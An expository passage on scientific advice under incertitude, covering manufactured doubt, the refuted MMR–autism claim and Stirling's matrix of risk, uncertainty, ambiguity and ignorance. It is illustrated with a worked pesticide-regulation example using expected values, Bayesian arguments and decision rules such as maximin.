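### Manufactured doubt and the MMR vaccine

In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote that "doubt is our product". Cigarette makers did not have to prove that smoking was safe, as long as the public believed that scientists still disagreed. A rule requiring advisers to present every rival interpretation would have helped them.

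Stirling replies that plural advice, though not immune to political pressure, makes that pressure more visible. He wants advisers to state the assumptions, values and interests behind each interpretation. A reader would then learn that doubts about the harms of smoking came largely from researchers paid by the tobacco industry. This helps with sponsored doubt, but much less when the people raising the doubt are sincere.

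The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine is such a case. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet* of 12 children, with no comparison group, and suggested a possible link between the vaccine, bowel disease and autism. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received the vaccine fell from about 92 per cent in the mid-1990s to about 80 per cent in 2003–04. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010.

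In their 2007 working paper, Stirling and colleagues use the dispute as an example of officials treating every kind of doubt as a question of risk. Health officials compared the risks of the disease with the much smaller risks of side effects. Some parents' groups and sympathetic scientists replied that certain children might be unusually sensitive, and that studies of whole populations could miss them. Stirling and colleagues attribute this claim to the parents and scientists without endorsing it, but they list the possibility among the uncertainties that officials overlooked, and they cite no large study of the question.

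Large studies have found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. Kreesten Madsen and colleagues reported this in 2002, five years before the working paper, after following 537,303 children in Denmark. Anders Hviid and colleagues found the same in 2019 among another 657,461 Danish children. They also found no higher risk of autism after vaccination among children who might be more sensitive, including those with an autistic brother or sister.

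An adviser who presented "the vaccine causes autism" as one of several reasonable interpretations would therefore mislead parents. But people can accept all the evidence and still disagree about whether the state should make vaccination compulsory, or how to weigh a parent's choice against the protection of other people's children. Stirling and colleagues are right that statistics cannot settle those questions, but they group them with a factual claim that could be tested statistically.

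Stirling would presumably reply that he asks only for "reasonable" interpretations, but "Keep it complex" contains no test of what is reasonable, and the whole objection depends on that word. One possible test is the GM panel's preference for peer-reviewed research. That test would have admitted Wakefield's paper for 12 years, and it could exclude an early warning from farmers or patients that no scientist had yet investigated.

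Under a better rule, advisers would judge a claim by how it has fared in tests, not by where it appeared. They could include a suspicion if its supporters say what evidence would count against it. They would drop it once studies large enough to detect the claimed effect had found no such effect, and readmit it only if new evidence appeared. In 1998 this rule would have let advisers mention the suspected link as an untested idea based on 12 children. By 2002 it would have excluded the general claim that the vaccine was causing a substantial share of autism.

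Supporters of a refuted claim can always retreat to a smaller group of sensitive children. Advisers can answer by reporting the largest effect that the data still allow. About 1 per cent of the children in the 2019 study had a diagnosis of autism, and the upper end of the margin of error was a 2 per cent increase in that rate:

0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002, or about 2 extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated children

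The study's best estimate was that the vaccinated had slightly fewer cases. Someone still has to judge when a study is large enough, and a determined company would contest that judgement. But statisticians can calculate the size they need before a study begins, so the standard does not depend on who likes the result. The rule helps much less with harms that nobody can test for in advance, such as a kind of accident that has never happened.

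## The matrix of risk, uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance

Researchers could test the suspected link between the MMR vaccine and autism because the alleged harm was specific and both sides agreed on what it was. Advisers on a new technology may have no such agreement, or they may know which harm they fear but have no sound figure for how likely it is. Stirling sorts these situations with a two-by-two grid called the uncertainty matrix. He calls everything in the grid "incertitude" because "uncertainty" is the name of one of its cells.

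### Two axes and four cells

The flood-barrier calculation multiplied the value of an outcome by its probability, and an analyst's knowledge of either can be weak. The matrix's two axes are people's confidence in their knowledge of probabilities and of outcomes.

| | Confident about outcomes | Not confident about outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Confident about probabilities** | Risk | Ambiguity |
| **Not confident about probabilities** | Uncertainty | Ignorance |

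Under risk, outcomes are well defined and their probabilities are well founded. Under uncertainty, the outcomes are still well defined, but no single set of probabilities is justified. Under ambiguity, people dispute what the outcomes are, which of them matter or how to compare them, even if they know the probabilities. Under ignorance, nobody can fully specify either the outcomes or their probabilities, so surprise is possible.

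Stirling takes the strict sense of uncertainty from the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Many economists instead use "ambiguity" to mean unknown probabilities, which Stirling calls uncertainty.

### A new pesticide

Suppose a company applies to sell a new insecticide for oilseed rape, a crop that bees visit. The regulator first wants to know how many trained users it will poison. Farm workers have sprayed closely related chemicals for 20 years, doctors recognise the symptoms, and the records show about 3 cases a year for every 10,000 trained users. If 20,000 people use the new product, the regulator can expect about 6 cases a year. This is a case of risk, as long as the new chemical behaves like the older ones and its users are trained.

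The regulator also worries about cancer among people who eat tiny residues of the insecticide. Everyone agrees on what a tumour is, but toxicologists saw extra tumours only in rats that received large doses, and a person might take in a thousandth as much. That person's risk would be a thousandth of the rats' if risk falls in proportion to dose, but it may be zero if the body repairs small amounts of damage. The rat results fit both models, so the regulator faces uncertainty. Bayesians, who treat probability as a degree of belief, would still combine the models into one figure, but another expert could have equally good reason to weight them differently.

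Field trials then show that hives beside treated fields lose 5 per cent more bees and that farmers earn £60 more per hectare, and everyone accepts both figures. A beekeeper regards the dead bees as the harm that matters, while a farmer points to the income lost under a ban. An ecologist thinks the trials should have counted wild bumblebees, whose populations are harder to replace than hives. Repeating the trials would not settle this argument, which is about ambiguity. Stirling points out that ambiguity can persist even after the outcomes have occurred, so the regulator could know exactly how many bees had died and still face the same dispute.

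Finally, the insecticide might cause harm through a mechanism that nobody has thought of. No one can give an example for this product, because naming a mechanism would make it a suspicion that scientists could investigate. Regulators' only evidence that this kind of ignorance exists comes from earlier products, such as the refrigerant gases that chemists considered harmless before discovering that they destroy ozone.

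### Methods for each cell

*Looking to the Future of Food Governance* (Stirling, 2015), a talk to the European Food Safety Authority, matches methods to each condition. The right-hand column applies them to the invented pesticide.

| Condition | Methods Stirling lists | Possible use for the pesticide |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Risk assessment, cost-benefit analysis, decision theory, optimising models | Multiply the poisoning rate by the number of users |
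| Uncertainty | Interval analysis, sensitivity testing, decision heuristics, uncertainty factors, and rules on the burden of evidence and the onus of persuasion | Report the cancer risk under each dose model and set a cautious limit |
| Ambiguity | Scenarios, backcasting, interactive modelling, multicriteria mapping, Q-method, participatory deliberation | Ask beekeepers, farmers and ecologists to judge several ways of controlling pests |
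| Ignorance | Civic research, monitoring, flexibility, reversibility, diversity, resilience, agility, learning, adaptation | Monitor wildlife, issue a short licence and keep other pest controls in use |

Several methods for uncertainty are already routine in regulation. An uncertainty factor is a safety margin. For example, regulators commonly set a limit for people by dividing the highest dose that had no visible effect on animals by 100. In interval analysis, the analyst reports a range instead of a single figure. Decision heuristics are rules for choosing without probabilities, such as picking the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. The burden of evidence and the onus of persuasion concern how strong the proof must be and whether the company or its critics must provide it.

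The methods for ambiguity mostly draw out different views of the problem. In backcasting, participants describe a future they want, such as farming with few insecticides, and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In Q-method, participants sort statements by how strongly they agree with each, and a statistician looks for groups of people who sorted them similarly.

Unlike the other entries, flexibility, reversibility and diversity are features of a decision rather than ways of studying a problem, so they belong to commitment as much as to appraisal. Advisers can still compare options on these features. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) includes a checklist, adapted from a European Environment Agency report, that recommends looking at proxies for harm, including how far a chemical travels, how long it lasts and whether it builds up in living things.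 A regulator can measure all three without knowing what the harm would be. A ban on the insecticide would soon end any unforeseen damage that depends on continued exposure if the chemical breaks down within days, but would come too late for much of that damage if it lasts for decades.

Stirling calls the methods outside the risk cell "Cinderella methods" because he thinks institutions neglect them. In his *Nature* comment, he says they differ from the risk methods mainly in discouraging a single definitive interpretation. That is true of interval analysis but less so of an uncertainty factor, which gives the regulator one legal limit.

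### Overlapping cells and subjective confidence

The pesticide belongs in all four cells, as do most technologies. Stirling and colleagues call the four states "neither discrete nor mutually exclusive", and Stirling describes the scheme in his 2016 paper as a heuristic, or aid to thinking, rather than a taxonomy. He also varies where he places the methods, listing scenarios under ambiguity in the 2015 talk but recommending them for uncertainty in his 2012 article on bioscience. Both uses make sense, since people can use scenarios to explore either an unknown chance of drought or a disagreement about what farming is for.

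A polio vaccination campaign in northern Nigeria shows how more than one of these conditions can occur in the same dispute. The World Health Organization and the federal government presented the campaign as a way to eradicate a disease. According to Stirling and colleagues, Muslim and state spokespeople and many villagers rejected it as part of national and global efforts to weaken northern Muslims. Some parents in West Africa also feared that the vaccine caused sterility. Laboratory tests can help show that it does not, but they cannot establish whether a distant government deserves people's trust. Officials who treated the refusal only as a mistake about side effects would have addressed just part of the objection.

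Stirling also says that the matrix does not grade knowledge as objectively better or worse. In his 2012 article he calls the way people regard a body of knowledge "inherently subjective". Two experts can read the same rat study and place cancer from low doses in different cells of the matrix, because one trusts the proportional model and the other does not.

In his blog post *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, for example, Stirling reports that regulators' models put the average chance of a large radioactive release below one per million years for each nuclear reactor. Since then, one reactor at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima have melted down and released radioactivity. He puts the actual rate at more than one release per 4,000 years of reactor operation. With about 400 reactors in the world, that means roughly one release every ten years.

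Stirling's calculation counts reactors, but a single tsunami caused all three meltdowns at Fukushima. Counting accidents instead would halve the rate to about one in 8,000, or one accident somewhere in the world about every 20 years. The rate also averages over very different designs, so it does not refute the model of any particular reactor. But even the lower rate is more than a hundred times the one in the models. The modellers were confident enough to treat the danger as risk, and the record suggests that many of them were overconfident. This poses a problem for a purely subjective reading of the matrix, because it means people can be wrong about which cell they are in.

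### Wynne and the International Risk Governance Council

Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science at Lancaster University, offered a different set of four categories in *Uncertainty and environmental learning* (1992): risk, uncertainty, ignorance and indeterminacy. The first three roughly match Stirling's. Indeterminacy means that the result of a chain of causes is still open because it depends on what people and organisations go on to do.

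Even the pesticide's poisoning rate is partly indeterminate in this sense. It stays at 3 in 10,000 only if employers keep paying for training and workers keep wearing gloves. Approval could itself change their behaviour, for instance if workers took it to mean that gloves were unnecessary. Stirling's 2015 talk partly covers this by listing human factors and changing contexts under uncertainty. But an analyst who classes behaviour as uncertainty may treat it as an unknown number to estimate, whereas Wynne's category leads more directly to asking who will pay for the gloves.

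Wynne's four categories do not include ambiguity, although he had written about something close to it. His earlier paper, *Risk Assessment of Technological Systems*, separates ordinary technical uncertainty from incompatible, socially influenced definitions of the system that produces the risk. For example, a pesticide company might define that system as the product used according to its label, while a farm workers' union might define it as the product used in hot weather with a leaking sprayer. *Humankind and the Environment* (Faber, Manstetten and Proops, 1992) also distinguishes risk, uncertainty and ignorance, with no separate category for ambiguity.

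The International Risk Governance Council's 2005 framework sorts risk problems into simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous ones, and recommends wider participation as problems move from simple to ambiguous. Complexity, which has no cell in Stirling's matrix, means that a problem has many interacting causes. Parasites, bad weather, lost wildflowers and insecticides can all contribute to the decline of bees, for example. Experts may be able to untangle such causes with enough data, so complex problems mainly need better science. The council treats ignorance as one component of uncertainty, which makes ignorance easier for an agency to overlook. Its categories are otherwise close to Stirling's, and he has worked on precautionary regulation with Ortwin Renn, the framework's main author.

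### Uncertainty as part of risk

Stirling places risk and uncertainty in separate cells, but some risk scientists treat uncertainty as part of risk. Terje Aven, for example, defines risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty about them. On this view, a probability is only one way to describe the uncertainty, and analysts should also report how strong the knowledge behind it is. If they put the chances of poisoning and cancer at one in a million each, they could add that decades of records support the poisoning figure, while only a disputed model supports the cancer figure.

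This serves much of the same purpose as Stirling's probability axis, and it lets a regulator who needs a number keep one. The danger is that people will repeat the number without the warning attached to it. Aven shares some of Stirling's concern about loose language. *On Different Types of Uncertainties in the Context of the Precautionary Principle* (Aven, 2011) discusses the principle that governments may act against a serious threat before the science is complete. Almost every definition of the principle makes "scientific uncertainties" the trigger for action, but Aven finds that phrase unclear. He argues that invoking the principle should require more than an uncertain threat.

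*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026), a review that began with about 370 publications, found that the field has not settled on a meaning for "uncertainty". Some approaches treat it as a component of risk, while others, including Kutej and Rass's own, use it to describe how much confidence an estimate deserves. They keep ignorance separate from uncertainty because many methods assume that analysts know enough to write down at least a range. But they class ambiguity as a form of epistemic uncertainty, a lack of knowledge that better data, models or expert judgement can reduce.

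That classification affects the choice of method. Kutej and Rass mean vague terms and inconsistent definitions, which do cause some disputes about the pesticide. If one scientist counts dead bees and another counts dead colonies, they can agree on a definition and compare results. But the beekeeper and the farmer already understand each other and accept the same data. An agency that treated their disagreement as a lack of knowledge would pay for more research without resolving it.

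### Whether the axes are independent

Read strictly, the grid defines ambiguity as confidence about probabilities but not about outcomes. This seems impossible, because nobody can state the probability of a harm before deciding what the harm is. *Towards inclusive social appraisal* (Stirling, Hayes and Delborne, 2018) likewise describes risk assessment as starting with people's choice of what they want to protect, which determines what the analysts measure and predict.

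The beekeeper and the farmer show that ambiguity is possible, because they have good figures for two well-defined outcomes but disagree about which matters more. The ecologist's complaint is harder to fit into the matrix, because the trials did not measure wild bumblebees. Until someone measures them, the regulator faces a dispute about which outcome to study and has no probability for one of those outcomes. "Confident about probabilities" can therefore only mean confident about the probability of each outcome once someone has defined it.

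The ignorance cell has a different problem, because the outcome axis combines disputes about known outcomes with the failure to think of some outcomes at all. The grid places ignorance where people lack confidence about both probabilities and outcomes. The regulator is in that position if it has no agreed cancer probability and the farmer and the beekeeper disagree about what counts as harm, but nobody would call this ignorance, because every outcome has been named. Stirling and colleagues recognise the difference between disputed and unknown outcomes when they say that under ignorance the relevant factors are at least partly unknown as well as contestable, but a single axis cannot represent it.

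The objection therefore holds against the layout of the matrix. It is weaker against the four definitions, which an adviser can use as a checklist. For each part of a problem, the adviser can ask whether the probabilities are sound, whether people agree about what matters, and what harms nobody has yet looked for.

### Choosing a method

If confidence is subjective, the matrix gives an adviser no way to decide between people who place the same problem in different cells. Stirling and colleagues wrote in 2007 that expert calculation is "quite simply not applicable" outside the risk cell. But a manufacturer who trusts the threshold model will place low-dose cancer in that cell and consider calculation applicable, while a campaigner who distrusts every model will place it under uncertainty or ignorance.

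Stirling's later position is more moderate. His 2016 paper says that the other methods can supplement risk assessment and need not replace it, so an adviser who is unsure which cell of the matrix applies can use more than one method. The paper also proposes a screening step before appraisal, in which people with a stake in the issue apply detailed criteria to each case. They assign ambiguous aspects to a more participatory appraisal and others to ordinary risk assessment where they judge it sufficient, and they keep these assignments under review. Screening also saves money, because broad appraisals take more time and evidence, and few products need one for every aspect.

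Screening is still subjective, because the company and the campaigner will bring the same disagreement to the screening meeting. Whoever chooses the participants and writes the criteria can influence the result, just as the sponsor of a citizens' panel can. Stirling warns that simplistic versions of such a framework could be counterproductive, and mentions the fear that it will merely reinforce existing institutions.

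The participants can make their judgement less arbitrary by checking track records. Stirling, Hayes and Delborne say that observations must, at least in theory, be able to prove a risk prediction wrong. A screening panel could go further and ask whether analysts have used the same method on similar products, and how their predictions turned out. Poisoning forecasts for trained users would probably pass this test, because doctors see the cases within days. Forecasts of cancer from low doses would not, because a few extra tumours would go unnoticed among the many that people develop anyway. The manufacturer could still trust the threshold model, but would have no record of successful predictions to show the panel.

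Mistakes in either direction do harm. A regulator who treats a well-understood danger as deeply uncertain may keep a useful product off the market while farmers keep spraying something worse. Stirling writes much more about the opposite mistake, in which officials present a guess as a calculation. If the panel cannot agree on where low-dose cancer belongs in the matrix, it can report both placements to the minister and explain what evidence would change each side's mind.

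## Uncertainty: when no single probability is justified

A statistician might tell the regulator that low-dose cancer doesn't need a separate category, because someone can always estimate the chance that the residues are harmful, even if the estimate is little more than a guess. The regulator could then calculate an expected value, as it does for poisonings. Economists and statisticians have argued for more than a century about whether to treat such a guess the same way as a rate taken from records.

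### Knight and Keynes

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the American economist Frank Knight (1921) described three ways people arrive at a probability. They can calculate the chance of rolling a six from the symmetry of the die. An insurer can't calculate the chance of a house fire this way, but can count how many similar houses have burned. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither, because there are too few similar decisions to count, and has to rely on judgement. Knight called the first two cases risk and the third uncertainty.

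Risk in this sense need not be much of a problem for a business. Champagne makers lose a steady share of their bottles to bursting, so they treat the loss as a regular cost, like wages. The manufacturer cannot budget in this way for the loss from a misjudged investment in a factory.

Knight insisted that even under uncertainty, a manufacturer forms an estimate and also judges how likely it is to be correct. He regarded the difference between statistics and estimates as a matter of degree, and conceded that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to someone facing an isolated decision. That concession helps his critics, but Knight was describing one person acting on their own opinion, whereas a regulator acts for millions of people with different opinions.

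The British economist John Maynard Keynes reached a similar view through a different argument. In *A Treatise on Probability*, also from 1921, he treated probability as the degree to which evidence supports a conclusion. He thought this degree often cannot be expressed as an exact number. Sometimes the evidence shows only that one conclusion is more probable than another, and sometimes it does not show even that. He noted that insurance brokers quoted different premiums on the same evidence.

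In *The General Theory of Employment*, an article defending his book of the previous year, Keynes (1937) ranked several cases by how uncertain they are. Roulette is not uncertain in his sense, life expectancy is slightly uncertain, and the weather is moderately uncertain. The prospect of a European war and the price of copper in 20 years' time are fully uncertain. Of these he wrote, "We simply do not know." He added that people still have to act, so they mostly assume that the future will resemble the present, trust current prices and copy one another. Keynes thought these habits could collapse without warning.

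### What de Finetti meant

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician and former insurance actuary, wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" in his 1974 preface to *Theory of Probability*. Bayesian Spectacles' *Probability Does Not Exist Part III* reproduces the preface with comments. De Finetti compared belief in objective probabilities to belief in witches. In his view, a probability is a person's degree of belief, and it can concern something already fixed. For example, someone who has not looked up the 2,001st digit of pi can reasonably give each possible digit a one in ten chance.

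Costa (2026) explains in *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"* that de Finetti regarded the rules of probability as the logic anyone must follow to keep their beliefs consistent. Many readers mistake his line for a rejection of probability itself.

Stirling has quoted de Finetti's line "probability does not exist" to describe uncertainty in the strict sense, as though probability did exist under risk, where there are enough records to estimate it. This misrepresents de Finetti, who denied objective probability even for dice and house fires, and who thought people could give a subjective probability for anything. So his line doesn't support separating risk from uncertainty.

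Some of de Finetti's less famous work is much closer to Stirling's view. *De Finetti on Uncertainty*, a study of his untranslated Italian writings, cites a 1967 textbook in which he reinterpreted Knight. De Finetti suggested that what Knight called risks are cases where different people's probabilities are close together, which is why insurers can agree on a premium. Where informed people's probabilities differ widely, the market may fail. He thought this boundary was too blurred to justify Knight's two terms, but he accepted that disagreement matters even when each person has an exact probability.

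### The Bayesian objection

Bayesians have an argument that the uncertainty cell is empty. It has four premises.

1. People reveal their beliefs by the bets they would accept. If a toxicologist would pay at most £10 for a ticket worth £100 if the residues cause cancer, the toxicologist's probability is 10 ÷ 100 = 0.1.
2. Anyone who has to decide is in effect betting. The regulator stakes people's health or farmers' income on the answer, whether it approves the insecticide or not.
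3. The bets must be consistent. Someone who pays £60 for that ticket, and another £60 for one worth £100 if the residues are harmless, spends £120 to win £100 whatever happens. De Finetti proved that people can rule out such certain losses only if their betting prices obey the ordinary rules of probability.
4. Consistent choices imply probabilities even when nobody mentions any. The American statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that people whose choices satisfy certain axioms should act as if they were maximising expected utility, a measure of how much they value each outcome, weighted by subjective probabilities. As Heal and Millner (2017) point out, the axioms do not assume that probabilities exist.

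It seems to follow that every well-defined outcome has a probability, and that uncertainty is only risk with a more subjective probability. The economist Milton Friedman accepted this and rejected Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty.

The first premise is the easiest to doubt, because people often refuse to bet either way. Dow (2016), in *Uncertainty*, cites the frozen markets of the financial crisis as evidence that traders sometimes will not or cannot name a price, although defenders of subjective probability liked to point out that Lloyd's of London would insure against the capture of the Loch Ness Monster. Even Savage found it hard to give an exact probability of war in the near future, and he and de Finetti wrote in 1962 that they did not aim to bet on everything.

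The regulator can't decline in this way, because leaving the insecticide off the market is also a decision, so the objection is stronger for regulators than for traders. A numerical example makes it easier to see what the objection establishes about the insecticide.

### The pesticide in numbers

Suppose the regulator can approve the insecticide or hold it back, allowing it only on a few farms while studies continue. Everyone accepts the values below, in millions of pounds, so only the probability is in dispute. Holding back still does some harm if the residues cause cancer, because some people will eat food from those farms.

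| | Residues harmless | Residues cause cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Approve** | 100 | −400 |
| **Hold back** | 40 | −20 |

If p is the probability that the residues cause cancer, the expected values are:

approve: 100(1 − p) − 400p = 100 − 500p

hold back: 40(1 − p) − 20p = 40 − 60p

The two are equal when 440p = 60, or p ≈ 0.136. Approval is better below that figure and worse above it.

One toxicologist trusts the threshold model, in which tiny doses do no harm, and puts p at 0.01. Another trusts the proportional model and puts it at 0.30.

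| Probability of harm | Approve | Hold back | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95 | 39.4 | Approve |
| 0.10 | 50 | 34 | Approve |
| 0.20 | 0 | 28 | Hold back |
| 0.30 | −50 | 22 | Hold back |

A Bayesian can correctly say that a regulator who approves the product is acting as if p were below 0.136, but this doesn't tell the regulator whether p really is below 0.136, which is what it asked the toxicologists.

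### Stirling's reply

Stirling accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty, but he denies that their calculations can produce "a single objectively aggregate value". He can therefore grant all four premises for each toxicologist separately. Neither de Finetti's proof nor Savage's requires two people to agree, so a toxicologist who assigns 0.01 and one who assigns 0.30 can be equally consistent.

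One good Bayesian answer is that people who start with different probabilities usually move closer together as they see the same evidence. This answer works for poisonings, where new cases arrive every year. But for cancer caused by low doses, the regulator has to decide long before toxicologists could have enough evidence to agree.

The other answer is to average their opinions. The ordinary average of 0.01 and 0.30 is 0.155, which favours holding back. But statisticians also combine probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives about 0.06 and favours approval. Both methods have serious defenders, so if a committee reports only the average, its choice of formula has decided between approval and holding back.

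Stirling's reply is still limited, because a strict subjectivist would say that the poisoning rate has no single objective value either. It differs from low-dose cancer in that people who have read the records give nearly the same figure. The border between risk and uncertainty therefore depends on how far informed people agree, as de Finetti suggested, and it can move as evidence comes in.

Disagreement alone does not justify a wider range. If a campaigner says 0.9 and a manufacturer says zero, advisers should include either figure only if its proponent can point to evidence for it. The range of 0.01 to 0.30 is worth reporting because a biological model supports each end.

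### Imprecise probability

Some statisticians take a middle position and describe belief with a range of probabilities. In 1961 the British statistician Cedric Smith showed how to do this with bets. A third toxicologist might pay up to £5 for the £100 ticket, refuse to sell one for less than £20, and not trade at any price in between. The range is then 0.05 to 0.20, and nobody can exploit these prices to guarantee a profit. Smith kept de Finetti's rule against guaranteed losses but dropped the demand for one exact price.

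De Finetti and Savage objected that giving a range of probabilities means choosing two exact numbers instead of one. They also said that people have resolved their hesitation once they make a decision. But they accepted that ranges could help when a group has to decide together, as expert committees usually do.

A 1938 example from de Finetti shows how a group can agree on a range of probabilities without agreeing on a single number. Suppose a die is slightly longer than it is wide. Everyone accepts that its four oblong faces are equally likely to come up, that its two square faces are equally likely, and that an oblong face is more likely than a square one. The probability of any one oblong face must therefore lie between 1/6 and 1/4, but people can still disagree about where.

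The objection about exact endpoints also matters less in practice than it seems. For the insecticide decision, it makes no difference whether the upper end is 0.30, 0.25 or 0.20, because all three are above 0.136. The regulator needs to know only whether the range crosses that point. If new studies brought the upper end down to 0.10, the first two toxicologists would both favour approval, and the advisers could honestly give a single recommendation.

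Imprecise probability remains a minority approach. Kutej and Rass found that ordinary probabilistic methods still dominate risk management, and they left imprecise probability out of their main classification because it only partly fits the methods in common use.

### Rules for choosing without probabilities

If the range of probabilities crosses 0.136, the regulator cannot use it to choose between the options. Decision theorists have proposed rules that need only the values of the outcomes. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case, and maximax picks the option with the best best case. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between an option's value and that of the best choice in hindsight. Holding back has a regret of 60 (100 − 40) if the residues prove harmless, and approving has a regret of 380 (−20 − (−400)) if they cause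 cancer, so this rule picks holding back.

| Rule | Figure compared | Approve | Hold back | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Worst outcome | −400 | −20 | Hold back |
| Maximax | Best outcome | 100 | 40 | Approve |
| Minimax regret | Largest regret | 380 | 60 | Hold back |

Two of the three rules favour holding back, but that majority does not settle the choice, because each rule expresses a different attitude to loss. An adviser who applies only one rule has chosen that attitude for the minister. Stirling wants advisers to present such rules conditionally, so that the minister can see which attitude leads to which choice.

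Minimax regret also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add a third option, approving the insecticide for every crop, worth 500 if the residues are harmless and −2,000 if they are not. Its largest regret is 1,980, so the rule rejects it. But the possible gain of 500 raises the largest regret for holding back to 460, and for ordinary approval to only 400. The rule now selects ordinary approval, although the two original options have not changed.

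### Sunstein on the worst case

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, agrees with Knight that uncertainty is real but doubts that regulators should respond by avoiding the worst case. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he answers Friedman with the example of Sunstein's own two Labradors, whose reactions to cars and strangers imply subjective probabilities but do not show that the dogs know the odds. In another example, which he borrows from the philosopher Jon Elster, a political scientist could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it would not be sensible to act on it.

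Sunstein thinks pure uncertainty is rare in regulation. Officials can usually put the probability within a range, which he calls bounded uncertainty, and sometimes they need no probability at all. If a rule costs $100 million and its benefits lie between $150 million and $5 billion, officials should adopt it.

Some philosophers defend maximin for the remaining cases. John Rawls thought it made sense when people cannot rely on probabilities, care little about gains above a guaranteed minimum, and would find the worst outcome of the other options unacceptable. Stephen Gardiner applied these conditions to environmental threats and added that the threat must be realistic.

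Sunstein replies that real precautions are rarely so cheap. A society that faced many possible catastrophes and spent heavily to eliminate the first might have nothing left for dangers that were less terrible but almost certain. He had been blunter in *Maximin* (Sunstein, 2020), where he called the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general but accepted it under certain conditions.

To see why, suppose instead that approving the pesticide were worth 2,000 if the residues were harmless and −30 if they caused cancer, with the values for holding back unchanged. The maximin choice would still be to hold the product back, giving up a possible 1,960 to avoid an extra loss of 10. That choice would have the higher expected value only if the probability of harm were above 0.99.

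Sunstein suggests asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternative, and what the regulator gives up by avoiding it. With the original figures, the worst case is 380 worse, and avoiding it gives up 60 if the residues are harmless. That makes holding back attractive, though a minister who knew that farmers badly needed the product could reasonably disagree. Sunstein offers no formula for the hardest cases, but he thinks strong precautions are reasonable when the probability of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

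### Reporting the result openly

The most useful result of a sensitivity test here is the turning point of 0.136, because the minister can compare it with each toxicologist's estimate. The advisers should also test the values. If the loss from approving a harmful product were 200 instead of 400, the turning point would rise to 0.25, and if the loss were 800, it would fall to about 0.07. Both figures are still between 0.01 and 0.30, so better figures for the loss would not settle the disagreement on their own.

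In an interval analysis, the expected value of approving runs from −50 to 95, and that of holding back from 22 to 39.4. The wider interval shows that approval is the bigger gamble. One option is clearly better than the other for most probabilities in the range, but readers might miss this because the intervals overlap. Advisers should therefore print, beside the intervals, the probability at which the two options have equal expected value.

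Scenarios replace the probabilities with descriptions of how things could turn out. In one, the body repairs the damage and farmers gain a cheap product. In another, the damage accumulates, and doctors notice nothing for 20 years. In a third, pests become resistant and farmers spray twice as often, which raises people's exposure above anything in the original calculation. Scenarios can reveal missing factors such as resistance, but vivid ones can make an unlikely outcome seem probable, so advisers should say what evidence supports each.

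The same figures can be used to value further research. If a study showed before the decision whether the product was harmful, the regulator would approve it if harmless and hold it back if harmful. This would raise the expected value from £95 million to £98.8 million at a probability of harm of 0.01, and from £22 million to £64 million at 0.30. The gains are £3.8 million and £42 million, so both toxicologists should support a conclusive study that costs £2 million and causes no delay, even though they disagree about what to do without it.

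Regulatory science already allows some reporting of this kind. EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency, recognises that assessors may be unable to quantify some uncertainties even when the question is well defined. It treats this limit as specific to the assessor and the evidence available at the time, so another assessor, or the same one after a new study, may be able to give a number.

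## Ambiguity: when the outcomes themselves are in dispute

In the British farm trials of weedkiller-resistant crops, researchers grew GM and conventional varieties side by side and compared the wildlife. Their first results, published in autumn 2003, showed that GM beet and spring oilseed rape had harmed wildlife compared with the conventional crops, while GM maize had benefited it. Some scientists objected that the researchers had asked the wrong question and should have compared the GM crops with conventionally bred crops that also resist weedkiller, because that would show what the genetic modification itself had done.

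The following year, Stirling and Sue Mayer, who ran the campaign group GeneWatch UK, discussed the objection in *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer*. They call it a legitimate argument that scientists cannot settle on their own. The objectors did not need to find any mistake in the counts of weeds and insects.

Ambiguity differs from uncertainty because people can still disagree after the event has happened and everyone knows the facts. Learning for certain whether the residues cause cancer would settle the dispute between the two toxicologists who put the chance at 0.01 and 0.30. But the scientists were arguing over the farm trials even though they already had the results.

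### What people disagree about

Stirling and colleagues write that people can dispute how to select, bound, partition, measure and prioritise outcomes, among other things. Most of these disputes arose in the GM debate.

Selecting means deciding which effects count as harm. According to Stirling, different people in the GM debate took harm to mean illness, damage to ecosystems, less diverse crops, the loss of indigenous food cultures, poorer rural livelihoods, greater vulnerability to climate change or control of intellectual property. A toxicologist can study illness thoroughly without learning anything about patents. People who agree that GM crops are changing the seed industry can still disagree about whether that is a harm, since a seed company may regard its patents as a fair return on research.

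Bounding means deciding how far to follow the effects. The farm trials mostly measured the consequences of spraying differently, which some scientists did not regard as an effect of the GM crop. In 2001 the European Union had required its regulators to consider indirect effects from changes in farming practice. Legislators could have drawn that boundary elsewhere without getting any fact wrong.

Partitioning means dividing the outcomes into categories. Suppose an analyst gives equal weight to health, income and wildlife, so wildlife makes up a third of the total. If the analyst splits wildlife into bees, birds and soil life, and again weights every category equally, its share rises to three-fifths.

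Even people who agree on the categories may measure them differently. Researchers can count weed seeds in a field much more easily than the birds that eat them, because birds fly from farm to farm. But a birdwatcher may care about the seeds only as food for birds, and may doubt that fewer seeds in one field will mean fewer birds in the district.

The most familiar kind of dispute is over prioritising, or ranking, outcomes. Stirling asks what sort of expertise could settle the relative importance of harm to adults or children, workers or other citizens, present or future generations, and humans or animals. An epidemiologist can count the cases in each group, but the counts do not show how many sick workers should weigh as much as one sick child.

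### The regulator's question

Regulators also have to decide which questions to ask about a product. Suppose the new insecticide poisons 3 in every 10,000 trained users a year, an older one poisons 5, and rotating crops to keep pests down poisons nobody.

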